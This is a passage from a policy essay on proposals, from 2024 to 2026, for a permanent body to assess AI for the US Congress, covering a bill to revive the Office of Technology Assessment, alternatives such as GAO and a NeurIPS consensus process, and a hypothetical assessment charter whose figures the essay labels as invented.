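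The result seems to have had less influence on decisions. Anthropic kept its stronger safeguards and extended them to later models. That was reasonable, since the trial tested older systems and could not rule out a doubling, but it suggests that the company would have done much the same without the trial. A trial takes months, and developers typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. A trial can therefore only lead them to tighten safeguards after release, which is too late for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall it.

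## Proposals for a standing body to assess AI, 2024 to 2026

One argument for a permanent body to assess AI is that a single trial soon goes out of date, and somebody then has to decide whether to repeat it. The most concrete proposal is a bill that five members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 29 October 2026. It would rebuild OTA, which lost its funding in 1995, as a Congressional Office of Technology.

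### The bill and the 1972 law

Mark Takano, a Democrat, leads the sponsors, with three other Democrats (Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster) and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. They want the office for somewhat different reasons. In their announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Casten asks how many revolutionary technologies Congress has failed to fund. Obernolte wants legislation that does not hinder innovation unnecessarily.

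According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office's main duties would be to report on important trends in science and technology and answer questions within two weeks. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. The bill names no budget. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, a little over a quarter of OTA's 1995 funding even before adjusting for inflation.

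The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), an earlier bill from the four Democrats, shows in detail how they wanted to amend the 1972 law that created OTA:

| | 1972 law | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request an assessment | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Any member or committee, the board or the director |
| Who appoints the board | The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore | The leaders of both parties in each house, jointly |
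| Quick briefings and help with drafting bills | Not a listed duty | A duty, with no review by the board |
| Findings of completed studies | The office may publish them | The office must publish them |
| Balance between the parties | Equal seats on the board | Equal seats and, as far as practicable, equal numbers of assessments for each party |

The 2026 bill may differ on some of these points. For example, its two-week limit is new, since the 2023 bill called only for speed.

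Most of the 2023 changes respond sensibly to OTA's history, but two could cause problems. If Democrats sent in 40 good requests and Republicans sent in five, answering the same number from each party would leave 35 of the Democrats' requests unanswered. Briefings without review could repeat the trouble over OTA's 1984 missile defence paper, which its board had not approved.

### Prospects in the new Congress

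The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again. Earlier versions never got out of committee. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), a page on a bill-tracking website, lists 51 Democrats and one Republican as sponsors of the first. The 2022 version had 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, according to LegiScan. In 2023 the House bill again had no Republican sponsor, though Republican Senator Thom Tillis co-sponsored the Senate version.

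Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but they also controlled both houses in 2022, when the bill died in committee. Funding has also been an obstacle. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending law left the money out. Many more legislators now worry about AI, which is the best reason to expect a different result this time.

Kinzler (2026) argues in *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* that Democrats could bring the office back without legislation. The 1972 law still stands, so Congress would mainly need to appoint a board and fund the office in its annual budget. This is probably the quickest route, but it would bring back the rule that ordinary members of Congress cannot request an assessment. A new board could work around this rule by adopting members' questions as its own.

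### Four other designs

Congress could instead enlarge GAO's assessment team, which already gives quick answers and carries out long assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* argues for a separate office that would do both, and describes GAO as mainly evaluating existing programmes. A better argument against relying on GAO is that its audits antagonise people. Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, reports that a House committee approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO's funding in June 2025. Although this was only a committee vote, it shows that a dispute over a large agency's other work can put its assessment team at risk.

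The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a government body, has drafted another bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). It would create a congressional science adviser, whose office the commission describes as a central, nonpartisan hub for Congress's scientific resources. In July 2026 the draft still needed a sponsor in each house. The office could help members find existing work, but someone would still have to study unanswered questions.

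Researchers could also organise an assessment themselves. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He thinks no established body gets scientists to agree on what the evidence means for AI policy, a task he distinguishes from producing evidence and summarising it. He suggests starting with low-cost trials: a year-round working group, a category for papers that help build consensus, and conference debates with surveys before and after.

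NeurIPS would begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models regulators should trust, and leave aside whether to regulate AI. Another suitable question is how much computing power a company can use to train a model before special rules apply. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals that set the lowest threshold at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

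Some AI researchers may object that NeurIPS should stay out of policy, or that they disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that the conference already publishes work on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of joint work brought them together. He adds that people who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. The 2025 joint statement by authors with opposing views of AI's future supports this point, since they all backed independent audits.

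The remaining option is to keep several international reports with different subjects and sponsors, as governments do now with the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, which is a serious problem if a regulator needs one agreed test. Several reports seem better for a question like loss of control, on which experts disagree widely, because readers can treat agreement between separate teams as evidence and disagreement as a warning. This requires independent teams, however, and the two current reports share a chair.

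### Access to unpublished models and data

The 2023 bill gives the office no power to obtain AI companies' models or records, and Will mentions no such power in the 2026 version. This is a large gap, since GAO has found that developers don't disclose key information. A NeurIPS working group would include company researchers who know some of this information but may not be free to share it.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models. None had regulatory powers, so they had to work closely with companies. Critics feared that this would make them less impartial, because an institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to annoy it. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure. Companies can fairly object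 that outsiders might leak valuable secrets, but an assessor could largely address this concern by working on the company's premises and publishing results without the technical details.

Access alone would not settle much, because tests of AI are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in a test's wording can alter the result considerably. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti recommends first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers to intervene, then designing a test to produce it. His example was a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. The Boston trial later tested part of that question safely.

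### Speed

If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, a two-week limit would leave the new office with about twenty open questions at any time. Its staff could answer them only from existing knowledge. That would often be enough for a legislator who has to vote next month, but it would not resolve a dispute that depends on a study nobody has done. The supporters' $6 million would pay for three trials like the one in Boston, with almost nothing left for staff.

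Critics of fast answers can cite the missile defence paper, and critics of slow ones can cite the models released during the Boston trial. The office could use briefings to report what is known and longer assessments to find out more, provided that every assessment says when it expires. Standards also need updating. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise computing thresholds every couple of months, but a conference like NeurIPS meets only once a year. Bommasani's working group could act between meetings, although it would then represent far fewer researchers.

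### Independence

Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ roughly 360 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) also describes a draft bill from the AI industry that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A legislator without technical advice might not think to ask whether anyone can show, before a model's release, that such a risk is "imminent".

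The sponsors made the same complaint about corporate advice in a letter published by Rep. Mark Takano (2023). But their plan to borrow staff from industry would bring some of the problem into the office. An engineer who expects to return to an AI company next year has a reason to be gentle with it, and someone on leave from a campaign group has a similar reason to please that group. Refusing all such people would be worse, because many people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. The office could have permanent staff write the findings and borrowed staff advise them, but this would cost more.

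Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that industry figures help run it. He thinks the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison is weak. A reviewer with an interest in one paper can step aside because thousands of others can take over, but nearly every researcher with an industry salary or grant has an interest in a finding that affects how governments regulate the whole industry.

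### Demand from legislators

Letting any member request an assessment should give many more of them a reason to keep the office. The 2023 bill also provides for a yearly meeting where members can suggest subjects to the board, and a yearly report on how many requests came in and what happened to them. The report would show early whether one party was losing interest. A similar report could have helped OTA's supporters notice this before 1995.

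Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists recommends "boundary spanning", which means finding out what evidence decision-makers could use, and when, and building the relationships needed to get it to them. A staff member who does this might learn of a planned bill on AI agents months before the vote, in time for the office to study the question. This approach could lead the office to study whatever is in the news and neglect slower or less likely problems. The director's power to start studies without a request would help prevent this.

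NeurIPS does not have to satisfy legislators, but companies and regulators need to know which tests count as "state of the art" under the EU's AI Act.

### Objections to any official assessor

An assessor could fall under the influence of a party as well as an industry. Kinzler and Moran both present OTA's closure as an attack by conservatives, although a Republican led the effort to save it. Republicans who hear only this account may reasonably suspect that the new office is meant to work against them. Shared control of the board partly addresses that concern, and support from Obernolte, a Republican, probably matters more than his single vote.

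Trying to be fair to both sides can also mislead. If 95 experts hold one view and five hold another, a panel with equal numbers from each side will make the experts look evenly divided. An assessor can reduce this distortion by reporting how many experts hold each view, but should still answer the minority's arguments, because the five may be right.

Legislators may also ask for a study to avoid a decision. Who gains from the delay depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that governments must show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. A company can release its model during the study under the first rule but has to wait under the second, so its opponents then gain from a slow study. A fixed deadline limits how much either side can gain from delay, and legislators can agree at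 the start not to postpone a vote because of the study.

A single official assessment can crowd out dissent. Bommasani reports the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes, which scientists can estimate numerically, and so may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a similar process for AI could leave out the main subject of dispute. The IPCC's practice of describing alternative interpretations is a good start, but signed dissents would do more because readers could judge the objections for themselves.

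### An illustrative charter

The following charter is an illustration. No such assessment exists, and all the terms and figures are made up. Suppose one side in a dispute claims that AI makes research at the leading AI companies three times as fast, and the other side says less than 1.5 times.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | How much faster do experienced researchers at these companies finish a one-week project when they can use the company's best model than when they have no AI? |
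| Outside the scope | Whether AI will escape human control, and whether governments should slow its development |
| Panel | Two people nominated by each side, and five from neighbouring fields, such as statistics, with no income from AI companies or campaign groups in the past three years. Both sides may challenge any name |
| Access | Three companies each provide 40 projects, which the panel's staff supervise on site. Companies may remove secrets from the report but not results. The report lists every removal and refusal |
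| Test | A lottery assigns AI to 60 of the 120 projects. Judges who do not know which ones decide when each project is finished |
| Advance forecasts | Both sides publish their predictions, and what each result would do to their wider views, before the test starts |
| Dissent | Any panel member may add ten pages that nobody else can edit. Each finding shows how many members support it |
| Deadline | The panel starts on 1 March 2027 and reports by 31 August. If it is late, its staff publish the data and the latest draft |
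| Expiry | The finding about AI lapses on 28 February 2028. The figures for researchers without AI last until 31 August 2029 |

The test needs to be large enough to tell the two claims apart. Suppose about two-thirds of projects take between half and twice the typical time. The standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is then about 0.69. With 60 projects in each group, the standard error of the comparison is 0.69 × √(1/60 + 1/60), or about 0.127, so the 95 per cent range runs from the measured speed-up divided by 1.28 to the speed-up times 1.28. If AI appeared to double the researchers' speed, both sides would have been wrong, because the range would be about 1.6 to 2.6.

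The advance forecasts show whether the test is worth running. Say the wider dispute is whether AI progress will at least double its pace by the end of 2028. The worried side puts the chance at 50 per cent and the sceptics put it at 10 per cent:

| | Worried side | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the measured speed-up exceeds 2 | 75% | 20% | |
| Wider forecast now | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
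| Wider forecast if the speed-up exceeds 2 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Wider forecast if it does not | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Either result would narrow the gap. If the forecasts had shown that neither result would narrow it, the panel could have chosen a better question before spending the money.

The charter has weaknesses. Researchers would know whether they had AI, and might work less hard without it. A company that feared regulation could offer projects that its model handles badly, so the panel would need to choose from a longer list. Faster projects may not lead to faster progress, because researchers may still have to wait for computing time for their experiments. A sceptic could therefore accept that AI makes projects three times faster and still expect AI to advance at about the same pace.
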